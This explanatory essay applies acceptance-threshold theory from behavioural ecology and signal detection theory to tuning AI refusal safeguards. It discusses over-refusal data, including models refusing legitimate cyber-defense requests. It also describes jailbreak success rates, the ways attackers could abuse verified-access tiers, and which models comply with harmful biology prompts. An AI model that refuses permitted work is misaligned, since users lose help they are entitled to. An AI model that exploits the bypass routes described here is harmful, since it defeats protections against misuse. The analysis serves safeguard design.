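# What animal recognition thresholds can teach about tuning AI refusals and misuse safeguards

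## How do animals decide whom to accept, and how is an AI safeguard like them?

An acceptance threshold is how different a newcomer, or an egg in the nest, can be before an animal rejects it as not its own. Behavioural ecologists have a theory of how strict that threshold should be. Companies that run AI chatbots face the same kind of decision. Their systems should answer ordinary questions and refuse to help anyone build, say, a chemical weapon, but some ordinary questions closely resemble dangerous ones. The companies use mechanisms called safeguards to tell them apart, and must choose how strict to make each one.

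Honeybee guards stand at the hive entrance with their forelegs off the ground and their antennae pointing forward, and inspect other bees as they land. A guard uses the odour of its own colony as a template, as Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025) explain in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*. It lets in arrivals that match well enough and mauls those that do not. Robbers are hard to detect because they are also honeybees, so they smell similar even though they come from another hive.

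Suppose a user asks a chatbot how nerve agents act on the body's enzymes. A safety classifier, which can be a separate model or a reading of the main model's internal activity, scores requests and answers for harm. It gives the question a suspicion score, and the service refuses if that score is above a threshold the developer has chosen. A pharmacology student revising for an exam and a person who wants to poison a crowd may send nearly the same words, so any threshold will produce some mistakes.

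This comparison joins two separate literatures. Suarez, Scharf and colleagues (2020) come close to making it from the biological side. In *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems*, they hope that threshold models will help build "computationally based recognition systems" for biosecurity and public security, but they don't develop the idea further.

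### Reeve's model

The biologist H. Kern Reeve published the theory in 1989. It starts from three steps, which Liebert and Starks (2004) set out in *The action component of recognition systems*. First, the new arrival carries cues, such as an odour or the markings on an egg. Second, the evaluator (their word for whoever does the recognising) perceives those cues and compares them with an internal template. Third, the evaluator acts on the result. In the simplest version, it can only accept or reject.

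The comparison yields a degree of dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Nestmates do not all smell identical, so their values form a hump near the low end of the scale. Intruders' values form another hump higher up. If the two humps didn't overlap, a guard could set its threshold between them and never make a mistake. In honeybees they seem to overlap. *Recognition errors by honey bee (Apis mellifera) guards demonstrate overlapping cues* (Couvillon, Roy and Ratnieks, 2009) compared how often guards accepted bees with how often they accepted common wasps, and took the guards' mistakes as evidence that nestmates and intruder bees share part of the same range of cues.

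Overlap produces two kinds of mistake. A guard makes an acceptance error when it lets in an intruder that falls below the threshold, and a rejection error when it attacks a nestmate that falls above it. Lowering the threshold makes the guard stricter, because a smaller difference is then enough for rejection, so it makes fewer acceptance errors but more rejection errors. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Real guards show this trade-off. When bees from other colonies rob more, guards accept a smaller share of both intruders and nestmates, as Couvillon, Segers and colleagues (2013) note in *Context affects nestmate recognition errors*.

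Reeve puts the threshold at the point that gives the animal the greatest expected net gain in fitness. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review that Reeve co-wrote, lists what that point depends on: how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable arrivals, what it gains or loses by accepting or rejecting each, and how those gains and losses combine. With a few further assumptions, a short formula gives the exact position. Reeve's predictions about which way the threshold should move do not require any particular shape for the two humps. This helps because Liebert and Starks warn that biologists often cannot know the shapes, and that calculating an exact optimum may then be impossible. An AI developer has one advantage, since it can record the suspicion score of every request, but it still cannot be sure which senders meant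 harm.

The width of the humps matters as well as the distance between them. In the ant *Pseudomyrmex pallidus*, some colonies have one queen and some have several. Workers in the many-queen colonies have more genetically varied nestmates and are less aggressive towards outsiders. Liebert and Starks interpret this as fitting the model, in which more variety among the ants a worker should accept means more overlap with the ones it should reject, and a more permissive threshold then balances the two errors. If the same reasoning carries over, a chatbot open to the general public has a harder task than one that serves a single profession, because its legitimate users ask for a wider range of things.

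The model doesn't require the evaluator to think, or even to be an animal. Liebert and Starks apply it to the immune system, where the body's own cells are the desirable arrivals and pathogens the undesirable ones. Too strict a threshold leads to autoimmune disease, and too lax a one lets infections through, including those from pathogens whose surface molecules resemble the host's. This generality is the main reason to think the model might apply to software.

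Reeve worked out six versions for different situations, which Scharf and colleagues sort into guarding and searching:

- a guard whose payoff does not depend on what the rest of the population does;
- a guard whose payoff does depend on it;
- a searcher that settles once, such as a female looking for a single mate;
- a searcher that chooses repeatedly, such as a male looking for one mate after another;
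- a guard that protects a resource from robbers and competitors;
- a case in which costs and benefits do not simply add up, for instance because the intruder is a usurper or a cannibal.

The plain guard, first on that list, is the closest match for an AI safeguard. A guard judges candidates as they arrive and can accept any number of them, whereas a searcher must find candidates and commits itself heavily when it accepts one. Requests likewise come to a safeguard, and answering one doesn't stop the service from answering the next. The plain guard is also the version biologists have used most, accounting for two-thirds of the 294 papers that Scharf and colleagues could match to one of the six, and most direct tests on animals have agreed with the theory. The usurper case fits to some extent when the concern is a weapon that could kill thousands, because one successful attack may do most of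 the damage that a hundred would.

### Signal detection theory

Reeve built on signal detection theory, an older body of mathematics from engineering and psychology about observers who must answer yes or no on noisy evidence. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of someone on a foggy street deciding whether a person is approaching. The observer combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into one number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next. The observer answers yes when it passes a threshold.

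Four outcomes are possible. If a person is there, answering yes is a hit and answering no is a miss. If the street is empty, answering yes is a false alarm and answering no is a correct rejection. For a safeguard, the "signal" is an attack, meaning a request made for a harmful purpose. A hit is an attack that the safeguard refuses, and a miss is one that it answers.

The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) in both conditions, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the separability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

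d′ = (average with signal − average without signal) / standard deviation

An experimenter cannot see inside the observer, but can recover d′ from behaviour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In Landy's worked example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, their z-values are 0.784 and −0.385, and the difference between the z-values, d′, is 1.169. The observer's threshold is therefore 0.385 standard deviations above the no-signal average.

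The formula separates how good the evidence is from how readily the observer says yes, which raw error counts mix together. If d′ stays fixed and the threshold rises, hits and false alarms both become rarer. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each value of d′ has its own. A higher d′ bows the curve towards the corner where the observer catches every signal and raises no false alarms. Changing the threshold moves the observer along its current curve, but to reach a better curve it needs better evidence or a better reading of the evidence it has.

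In *Signal detection*, Sumner and Sumner describe a ferret that had learned to report whether it heard a tone in background noise by going to one of two water spouts. The experimenters kept the tone the same and changed how much water each spout gave. When the "yes" spout gave more water, the ferret answered yes more often, and its hits and false alarms moved along a curve close to the theoretical curve for a d′ of 1.4.

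Sumner and Sumner then turned to nest guards, using data that Rossi and colleagues had collected on carpenter ants. They treat the number of aggressive acts each introduced ant provoked as a measure of the guard's confidence. If a single aggressive act counts as a rejection, the ants rejected 82% of intruders but also 56% of their own nestmates. If a rejection requires at least four acts, the figures drop to 38% and 10%. The formula gives a d′ of about 0.76 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second, so they do not lie on exactly the same theoretical curve. The fitted curve does stay within the margins of error, which is decent support for a model this simple, though it comes from one dataset.

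Couvillon, Segers and colleagues found that honeybee guards accept more intruders when tested in a plastic arena than at the hive entrance. Sumner and Sumner used the theory to reanalyse this result and found that guards in the arena were both worse at telling bees apart (d′ fell) and more lenient (the threshold became more permissive). Similarly, a developer who sees more attacks getting through can't tell whether the safeguard has become worse at recognising attacks, more lenient, or both without also counting how many harmless requests it refuses.

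The simple version of the model assumes that the two distributions have equal spread, which may not be true of a classifier's scores. Landy points out that when one distribution is wider than the other, their curves cross twice, and the best rule may then need two cut-offs instead of one. The simple version is enough to show what a threshold can and cannot do.

### How an AI service refuses

Some refusals come from the model itself. During safety training, the developer teaches it to decline certain kinds of request, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons. The trained model has something like a threshold, since it declines some borderline requests and answers others, but there is no setting that adjusts it. To make the model stricter, the developer has to retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions.

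The refusals a model learns in training are easy to get around. A jailbreak is a way of writing a request that gets a harmful answer past the safeguards, and some are as simple as erratic capitalization. The AI company Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on a 2024 version of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% succeeded when training was the only safeguard, and 4.4% succeeded when classifiers were added.

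Those classifiers are either input classifiers, which read the request, or output classifiers, which read the answer. Both learn from a written list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude generates large numbers of example requests and answers from the list, and Anthropic has some of them translated into other languages or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also trains the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor to limit over-refusal, which means refusing requests that deserve an answer.

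A hive can't count on a second check like the one an AI safeguard can run on a model's output. Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues report that an intruder placed directly inside the colony is less likely to be rejected than one placed at the entrance, even after contact with about 30 bees. The templates also differ. A classifier like Anthropic's learns to detect harm, whereas a guard bee seems to know only the smell of its own kind. In *Honey bee guards recognise allospecific intruders via "different odours" not "harmful-intruder odours"*, guards met eight species of harmless arthropod and three harmful insects. They rejected every harmless species except woodlice at least about as often as they rejected wasps.

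Anthropic's first prototype withstood human attackers well but refused too many harmless queries. The updated version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic describes its robustness as similar to the prototype's. If so, the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because a looser threshold alone would have let more attacks through. The comparison is uncertain, though, because Anthropic tested the prototype with human attackers and the updated version with synthetic prompts.

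A service can also send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. The student with the pharmacology question still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model can supply. Reeve's guard has no such option because it can only accept or reject.

### Which term matches which

Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, identify three parties in every such encounter: the operator, such as a nest guard, which does the discriminating; the target, which the operator wants to accept; and the mimic, which gains when the operator confuses it with the target. For an AI service, the operator is the safeguard and the developer behind it, the target is a legitimate user, and the mimic is an attacker. Targets also benefit from accurate recognition and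 may put effort into it, much as a user whose request was refused may explain what the answer is for.

| Behavioural ecology | Signal detection theory | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, evaluator, operator | Observer | Safety classifier, or the model's trained refusal |
| Nestmate, target | No signal | Harmless request |
| Intruder, mimic | Signal | Attack |
| Cues, such as odour | Stimulus | Wording of the request and of the answer |
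| Template | No separate term | What the classifier has learned about allowed and forbidden content |
| Dissimilarity from the template | Strength of evidence | Suspicion score |
| Acceptance threshold | Criterion | Threshold for refusing |
| Acceptance error | Miss | Missed attack |
| Rejection error | False alarm | Wrong refusal |
| Degree of overlap between cues | d′ | Separability |
| Share of arrivals that are intruders | Prior probability of a signal | Base rate: the share of requests that are attacks |

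The two fields can use "positive" and "false alarm" in opposite senses. In machine learning, a classifier that looks for harm gives a "positive" when it flags something, so a false positive is a harmless request that it flagged, which in biology is a rejection error. But Liebert and Starks use "false alarms" for acceptance errors, in which fur seal pups respond to the calls of the wrong mother. Sumner and Sumner use "hit" both ways in one article, for accepting a nestmate in their honeybee example and for attacking an intruder in their ant example. The mathematics works with either convention, but a reader who carries an error rate from one field to the other without checking the label may loosen a safeguard when the evidence supports tightening it.

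## How strict should a safeguard be when attacks are rare?

If no bees try to rob a hive, a strict guard can only do harm, because every bee it rejects is one of its own. Reeve's model therefore predicts that guards should become more permissive as intruders become rarer. The same reasoning, applied to the bell curves of signal detection theory, gives an exact threshold for an AI safeguard.

### Deriving the threshold

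Suppose suspicion scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and d′ for attacks. A safeguard that refuses requests scoring above a threshold t wrongly refuses a share 1 − Φ(t) of harmless requests and misses a share Φ(t − d′) of attacks, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The rule needs two more numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of all requests that are attacks. The cost ratio, K, is how many wrong refusals are as bad as one missed attack. If a wrong refusal costs 1 unit, the expected cost per request is

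C(t) = (1 − p) × [1 − Φ(t)] + p × K × Φ(t − d′)

The first term is the cost of wrong refusals and the second is the cost of missed attacks. Raising t shrinks the first and enlarges the second, and the total is lowest where a tiny further rise would save exactly as much as it cost. With φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x, that point satisfies

(1 − p) × φ(t) = p × K × φ(t − d′)

or, rearranged,

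φ(t − d′) / φ(t) = ((1 − p) / p) / K = β

The left side is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the score t is under attack than under harmless use. β is the critical likelihood ratio, the value that the left side must reach before refusing pays. For two bell curves of equal width, the left side equals e raised to the power d′t − d′²/2. Taking logarithms gives

t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

When β is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. Rarer attacks increase β and raise the threshold, while a higher cost ratio reduces β and lowers it.

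In other words, the safeguard should refuse whenever the odds against an attack are less than K to 1. If the cost ratio K is 1,000, the safeguard should refuse a request that has a 1 in 500 chance of being an attack, even though the request is almost certainly harmless.

In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns apply this rule to airport security, using it to choose which passengers can go through a quicker check. They recommend recalculating the threshold as conditions change, because they expect the proportion of low-risk passengers to vary over time and between locations.

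### A worked example

Suppose that one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals. This ratio is only an illustration, since choosing one is a hard problem of its own. Suppose also that d′ is 3, which is generous by the standards of other fields. Scurich and colleagues list published values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test and between 1.5 and 2.7 for polygraphs, and note that values of 3 or more are rare.

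Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have a d′ above 4 on the company's own test figures, if they let through 4.4% of attacks and wrongly refused 0.38% of harmless requests. But those attacks were a fixed set of synthetic prompts, and a determined human attacker would probably do better, so a d′ of 3 is a reasonable figure to work with.

| Base rate (p) | β | Threshold (t) | Wrong refusals, as a share of harmless requests | Missed attacks, as a share of attacks | Harmless requests refused per attack stopped |
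|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | about 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% | about 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% | about 250 |

The safeguard is equally good at telling attacks from harmless requests in all three rows. Only the base rate differs, and that difference alone raises the optimal share of missed attacks from 6.7% to 51%.

At the middle rate, a million requests include 100 attacks. The safeguard stops 77 of them, misses 23 and refuses about 11,700 harmless requests, or about 150 for each attack stopped. That is still worthwhile under the assumption that stopping one attack justifies 1,000 wrong refusals.

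At the lowest attack rate, the best threshold lets through half of all attacks. Keeping the threshold at 1.5 would stop only four or five more attacks in every million requests, and would refuse about 65,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 15,000 for each extra attack stopped. By the example's measure, switching the safeguard off would be better than keeping the threshold at 1.5.

Even when attacks are rare, a lenient safeguard isn't justified if a missed attack would do enough harm. If a missed attack were as bad as 100,000 wrong refusals, β at the lowest attack rate would fall back to about 1 and the best threshold to 1.5. An argument for leniency based on rarity therefore also needs an estimate of how bad an attack would be.

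### Why most refusals hit harmless requests

At the middle rate, every million requests include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. A wrong-refusal rate of just 1.2% means the safeguard refuses about 12,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its refusals stop an attack. People often overlook this effect, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces the fallacy with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

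Axelsson then considers software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagines a small office whose computers write a million log entries a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, make 20 suspicious entries in a million. If the detector catches all 20 but also raises a false alarm on 1 harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could raise a false alarm on only 1 harmless entry in 100,000.

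Improving the detection rate does little to raise the share of alarms that are real. At that lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real if the detector catches 70% of the suspicious entries, and 66% are real if it catches all of them. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

The effect also works in reverse. When the detector raises no alarm, there is almost never a problem, but this would be true even of a poor detector because problems are so rare. Likewise, a developer could truthfully report that more than 99.9% of the requests its service answered were harmless, but at the middle rate, this would also be true if its safeguard refused requests at random.

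Axelsson's alarms go to a security officer, and he cites studies of industrial control rooms which suggest that operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. A chatbot's refusal, by contrast, takes effect whether or not anyone trusts it, so a safeguard can keep working at 150 wrong refusals per attack stopped, but the users it wrongly refuses go without help.

The ratio does matter for anything the developer does after a refusal. A developer that closed accounts at the first refusal would shut out about 150 innocent requesters for each attacker, assuming that each sent one request. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about hackers, who are such a small share of users that even when a good detector flags someone, that person may still be more likely to be innocent. Acting on every alarm is then costly, but ignoring alarms makes the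 detector useless. The article proposes policies that wait before responding.

### Do animals adjust to the rate of intrusion?

Honeybee colonies steal each other's honey when nectar is scarce. Chapman and colleagues (2009) explain that few bees rob when forage is good, probably because collecting food from flowers is less risky. The share of robbers among the bees a guard meets therefore changes with the season.

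*Adaptive shifts in honey bee guarding behavior* (2000), by Stephen Downs and Francis Ratnieks, describes one such change in southern Florida. According to the summary in *En garde* (Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues, 2008), guards rejected almost all intruders and some nestmates while nectar was short. Over several weeks the citrus trees bloomed, robbing fell to nothing, and the guards became more permissive.

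Another possible explanation for that result is that colonies feeding on the same blossom might come to smell alike, so guards would make more mistakes even if their threshold stayed the same. Downs, Ratnieks and colleagues tested this idea and reported evidence against it in *Honeybee guards do not use food-derived odors to recognise non-nestmates*.

Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues induced robbing themselves. In October, when there was little nectar, they put a dish of sugar syrup at the entrance of one hive in Sheffield. Its foragers found the syrup and recruited others, who also investigated five hives one to four metres away. Before and after this, the experimenters placed bees one at a time on the entrance platforms of those five hives and watched for three minutes to see whether the guards attacked. The experiment used 960 bees, and the observer did not know where each had come from.

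The guards became stricter within 15 minutes. They accepted 30% of intruders, down from 59%, and 52% of nestmates, down from 74%. The presence of more guards does not fully explain the change, because their number rose only from 1.9 to 2.3 per hive and the first guard to meet a bee also became stricter. The guards treated bees from the robbing hive no differently from bees from another hive that was not robbing, so they seem to have become warier of all bees.

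The guards were about as bad at telling bees apart after the robbing as before it, with a d′ of 0.42 before and 0.57 after. Their threshold moved much more, as Reeve's model predicts, from 0.64 standard deviations above the nestmate average to 0.05.

The experiment supports the predicted direction of the shift better than the exact formula. Under the equal-width formula, the guards behaved as if β had fallen by only about a quarter, but natural fights per guard, a rough measure of intrusion, rose about tenfold. Some of that rise must have come from guards picking more fights, but they still appear to have shifted much less than the optimum would require.

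### Cuckoo hosts

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the host has to decide which eggs to throw out. Keeping a cuckoo's egg or throwing out one of its own can do the host serious harm. Nicholas Davies, who has studied reed warblers since the 1980s, told the University of Cambridge that most of them have only one or two summers to breed, so a pair loses a great deal if it throws out its own egg or deserts the nest.

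*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports almost three decades of observations at Wicken Fen in England. Cuckoos laid in 24% of the reed warbler nests there in 1985 and in only 1% in 2012. In three periods, the researchers added one painted resin egg to each nest in a sample. Some resembled the warblers' own eggs, and others were plainly different. The researchers counted an egg as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete.

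The warblers rejected 74% of plainly different eggs in 1985–86 (31 of 42), 25% in 1997 (32 of 126) and 19% in 2012 (11 of 59). They rarely rejected eggs that looked like their own in any period if they hadn't just seen a model cuckoo at the nest. Seeing one raised the rejection of lookalike eggs from 1 of 25 to 9 of 23 in 1985–86, but had no detectable effect later, when cuckoos were scarce.

Thorogood and Davies also checked whether rejecting eggs had become riskier, which would be another reason for the warblers to do it less. They found no change in how often birds lost or damaged their own eggs while ejecting a model, although the 2012 figure is based on only five ejections. The warblers mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not become less aggressive in general. The study is therefore unusually close to the worked example, with a falling base rate and roughly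 constant harm from mistakes.

The study is observational, and other things may have changed over the decades. In 1985–86 alone, warblers that laid when cuckoos were more active were more likely to reject a foreign egg, though the trend was not statistically significant. But across Europe, reed warblers reject more eggs where cuckoos are more common, and the slope of that relationship is close to the one at Wicken Fen.

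*Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Yunnan, China, that raised the apparent risk of parasitism for grey bushchats, which lay blue eggs. When the researchers added a blue model egg to a nest, the birds rejected it in 1 nest out of 18. At 11 other nests, the researchers first added a white egg from another species, waited for the birds to reject it and then added the blue model. These birds rejected the blue egg in 6 nests. The samples are small, and the second group met the blue egg later in incubation, when they had had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like.

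Not every host adjusts its rejection rate to the risk of parasitism. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports that azure-winged magpies rejected foreign eggs in 13 of 16 nests before the cuckoos arrived and in all 15 nests tested afterwards, which is not a significant difference. Rejection was already so high that it had little room to increase. This behavior is also consistent with the model, because an egg that looks very different from the host's own will lie above any sensible threshold. If rejecting such an egg does the host little harm, the host has no reason to relax when cuckoos are away.

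### Doubts about the evidence

A model that can fit the results whether or not hosts adjust to risk is harder to refute, so it matters whether the experiments measure what they seem to. In *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) accept that hosts adjust to risk but raise several difficulties.

Several host species of thrush judge eggs by how brown they are rather than by overall dissimilarity. They reject eggs browner than their own but tolerate bluer ones, even when the difference in colour is just as large. A researcher who measured overall dissimilarity would therefore misjudge their threshold. An AI developer has a similar problem if a classifier's score rises with, say, technical vocabulary instead of harm.

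A host may also recognise a foreign egg and still accept it. Film of nests shows hosts pecking or touching a foreign egg, which they hardly ever do to their own, and then keeping it. They may have judged that ejecting it was too risky, for instance because it was heavy or because cuckoos were rare. Ruiz-Raya and Soler conclude that researchers cannot use how often a host rejects eggs to infer how well it recognises them. This is a limited problem for the theory, which is about when rejection pays, but it makes a low rejection rate poor evidence of a low d′.

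The third difficulty is that hosts learn. A bird that rejects more eggs in its second season may have a stricter threshold, or it may know better what its own eggs look like. The reed warbler data cannot fully separate these explanations, but the Sheffield bee data can, because the guards accepted fewer nestmates, whereas a better template would have led them to accept more.

### Estimating the attack rate

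Animals have to guess how common attacks are from what they can see, and they can guess wrong. *Costly conspicuousness reveals benefits of sexual dimorphism in brood parasitic diederik cuckoos* reports an experiment in which hosts rejected more eggs after seeing a model of a male cuckoo at the nest, but not after seeing a model of the female, which lays the eggs. The experiment had about ten nests per group.

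An AI developer has far more data than a warbler but, like the warbler, has trouble telling how common attacks are. It can count refusals, but most of those are mistakes, and nobody reports the attacks it misses. Even Axelsson, writing about ordinary computer break-ins, had to assume a rate because real figures were hard to get.

Suppose the developer looks for missed attacks by reading a random sample of 10,000 answered requests. At the middle rate, only about 1 answered request in 43,000 is an attack, so the sample would probably contain none. If it did contain one, the developer might not notice, since a dual-use request has the same wording whatever its purpose.

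The developer could instead work backwards from the overall refusal rate. If it knows how often the safeguard refuses harmless requests and how often it refuses attacks, it can solve for the base rate:

p = (overall refusal rate − wrong-refusal rate) / (share of attacks refused − wrong-refusal rate)

This works badly when attacks are rare, because the numerator is a tiny difference between two nearly equal numbers. At the middle rate, the safeguard refuses 1.176% of all requests and 1.168% of harmless ones. A developer who thought the rate for harmless requests was 1.160% would estimate twice as many attacks as there were.

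Red-team exercises, in which a company has people attack its own safeguards, can show how attacks score but not how common they are among ordinary users, because testers send almost nothing but attacks. That rate may also change after the developer sets the threshold, since attackers respond to what works.

The threshold depends on the logarithm of the base rate, so even a rough estimate is useful. With d′ at 3, a tenfold error moves the threshold by 0.77. A developer who assumes 1 attack in 10,000 ends up with about 1.8 times the lowest possible loss if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 2.2 times if it is 1 in 100,000. In this example, the second mistake makes the total loss greater than it would be with no safeguard. The threshold is more sensitive to the estimate when the classifier is less accurate. With d′ at 1, the same tenfold error would move it by 2.3.

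### Separate thresholds for trusted users

With a single threshold, the developer treats all users as one population. If the developer can identify a group in which attacks are rarer, the formula gives a higher threshold for that group. In the worked example, the attack rate might be 1 in 10,000 for the public and 1 in 100,000 for a verified group. Their thresholds would then be 2.27 and 3.04, and the safeguard would wrongly refuse verified users a tenth as often as the public.

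Anthropic runs a scheme of this kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available and has the stricter safeguards. Its classifiers block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), and most biology research tasks. When Fable blocks a request in either field, an older Claude model answers it. Organisations that need more access can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

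Security and biology professionals also have reason to want a separate threshold because their ordinary work looks suspicious. Suppose their harmless requests have an average score of 2 instead of 0, while attacks still average 3. At the public's threshold of 2.27, the safeguard would refuse 39% of those harmless requests.

Within such a group, d′ is only 1. Even if its members attacked as often as the public, at 1 in 10,000, the best threshold would be so high that it stopped fewer than 4% of attacks. The classifier is nearly useless at that threshold, so protection has to come from checking who is admitted to the group.

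That makes membership valuable to an attacker. In the simpler version of the example, with d′ at 3 for everyone, an attack has a 23% chance of getting past the public's threshold and a 51% chance of getting past the one for verified users. If attackers joined the verified group and added just 90 attacks per million requests, the group's base rate would rise to the public's, and rarity would no longer justify a looser threshold.

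Axelsson's list of threats to computer systems includes two ways this could happen. An outsider can steal a legitimate user's password, or an insider can abuse their own privileges. Verifying an organisation when it applies doesn't prevent either. Help Net Security reports that safeguards on both Claude models also monitor usage across multiple requests for patterns of misuse, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice such misuse after it has admitted the organisation.

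Scurich and colleagues found that the US Transportation Security Administration uses an element of chance in deciding which airport passengers get a quicker check. Passengers with better scores are more likely to get it, but no score guarantees it, so an adversary cannot rely on recruiting someone who looks safe. A developer could copy this by applying the threshold it uses for the public to a random share of verified users' requests. This would hinder some legitimate work, and it would deter an attacker only if a refusal could lead to something worse, such as a review that ends in losing the verified account.

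## What does a wrong refusal cost, and how should it be weighed against a missed attack?

In the formula for β, the cost ratio K and the odds of an attack appear only as a product. Raising K tenfold therefore moves the threshold exactly as far as raising the odds tenfold. In the running example, where d′ is 3, 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and K is 1,000, the best threshold is 2.27. Raising K to 10,000 lowers it to 1.5, and so does raising the attack rate to 1 in 1,000 with K still at 1,000.

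The attack rate is a matter of fact, though hard to measure, but K also depends on a value judgement, because someone has to weigh many small, near-certain losses against a tiny chance of a huge one. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the user $1 worth of time, and answering one attack adds a one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1,000, so K is 1,000. People could easily disagree tenfold about any of those figures. At the middle attack rate, the best safeguard misses 51% of attacks if K is 100 and 6.7% if K is 10,000.

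### The harm that a missed attack adds

A missed attack should be weighed by the harm that a refusal would have prevented. If an attacker can find the same instructions in a library, refusing delays him by an afternoon at most. OpenAI's policy on criminal wrongdoing uses a similar test, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The policy forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act but allows general information about the same subject.

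If nine out of ten refused attackers would get equally good help elsewhere, K falls from 1,000 to 100 and the best threshold rises from 2.27 to 3.04. At that threshold, the safeguard misses half of all attacks.

An attacker refused by one model seems able to find another that will at least attempt an answer. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse and gave each one to 19 models five times. Seven models refused every time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. But the test recorded only whether a model refused, and a weaker model's answer may be wrong or useless. A developer whose model is far more capable than the alternatives therefore can't assume that a refused attacker will do just as well without it.

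Wrongly refused users can go elsewhere too, so a wrong refusal does less harm. K falls only if attackers can replace the help more easily than legitimate users can. The argument also becomes circular if every developer relies on it, because each would be loosening its safeguards on the grounds that the others had loosened theirs.

### When one success is enough

So far, we have treated 20 missed attacks as twice as bad as 10. That makes sense for robbers, since ten can take ten times as much honey as one. It doesn't work for Reeve's usurper case, because once a usurper has taken over a nest, a second one has much less left to destroy.

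A simple version of this case (not Reeve's own equations) shows what it could mean for a catastrophic weapon. Suppose a single successful attack would do all the damage that any number could. If a safeguard faces 100 independent attacks and misses a share m of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^100

At the threshold of 2.27, this is practically certain. At 1.5 it is still 99.9%, so the stricter setting barely helps. To bring the chance down to 10%, the safeguard could miss only about 1 attack in 1,000, which at a d′ of 3 would mean refusing 53% of harmless requests. A developer in this position needs a better classifier or another safeguard, because any threshold strict enough to protect it would refuse too many harmless requests.

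Most missed attacks probably fail, since an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, skill and patience. If 1 missed attack in a million leads to disaster, the 23 missed at a threshold of 2.27 carry a total risk of about 0.0023%, and the 7 missed at 1.5 carry about 0.0007%. When risks are this small, the total is almost exactly their sum, so the ordinary formula still works, with a large K. The formula stops working once the service has missed so many attacks that a disaster is likely anyway.

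### How often do safeguards refuse harmless requests?

Researchers can count wrong refusals if they start with requests they know to be legitimate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They searched three AI models' replies to the defenders for phrases typical of refusals, and counted vague answers and polite deflections as well as outright refusals.

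The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% for those about analysing malware, but zero for those about analysing logs.

The ratio of 2.72 does not show that the words caused the refusals. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups of requests semantically equivalent, but they split the whole dataset by keyword instead of comparing matched pairs, so the requests with alarming words may also have asked for more alarming things. Keywords and claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted them well. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the phrase search found refusals in 50% of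 a sample of 200 replies, while human readers found them in 35%. All three models date from 2024.

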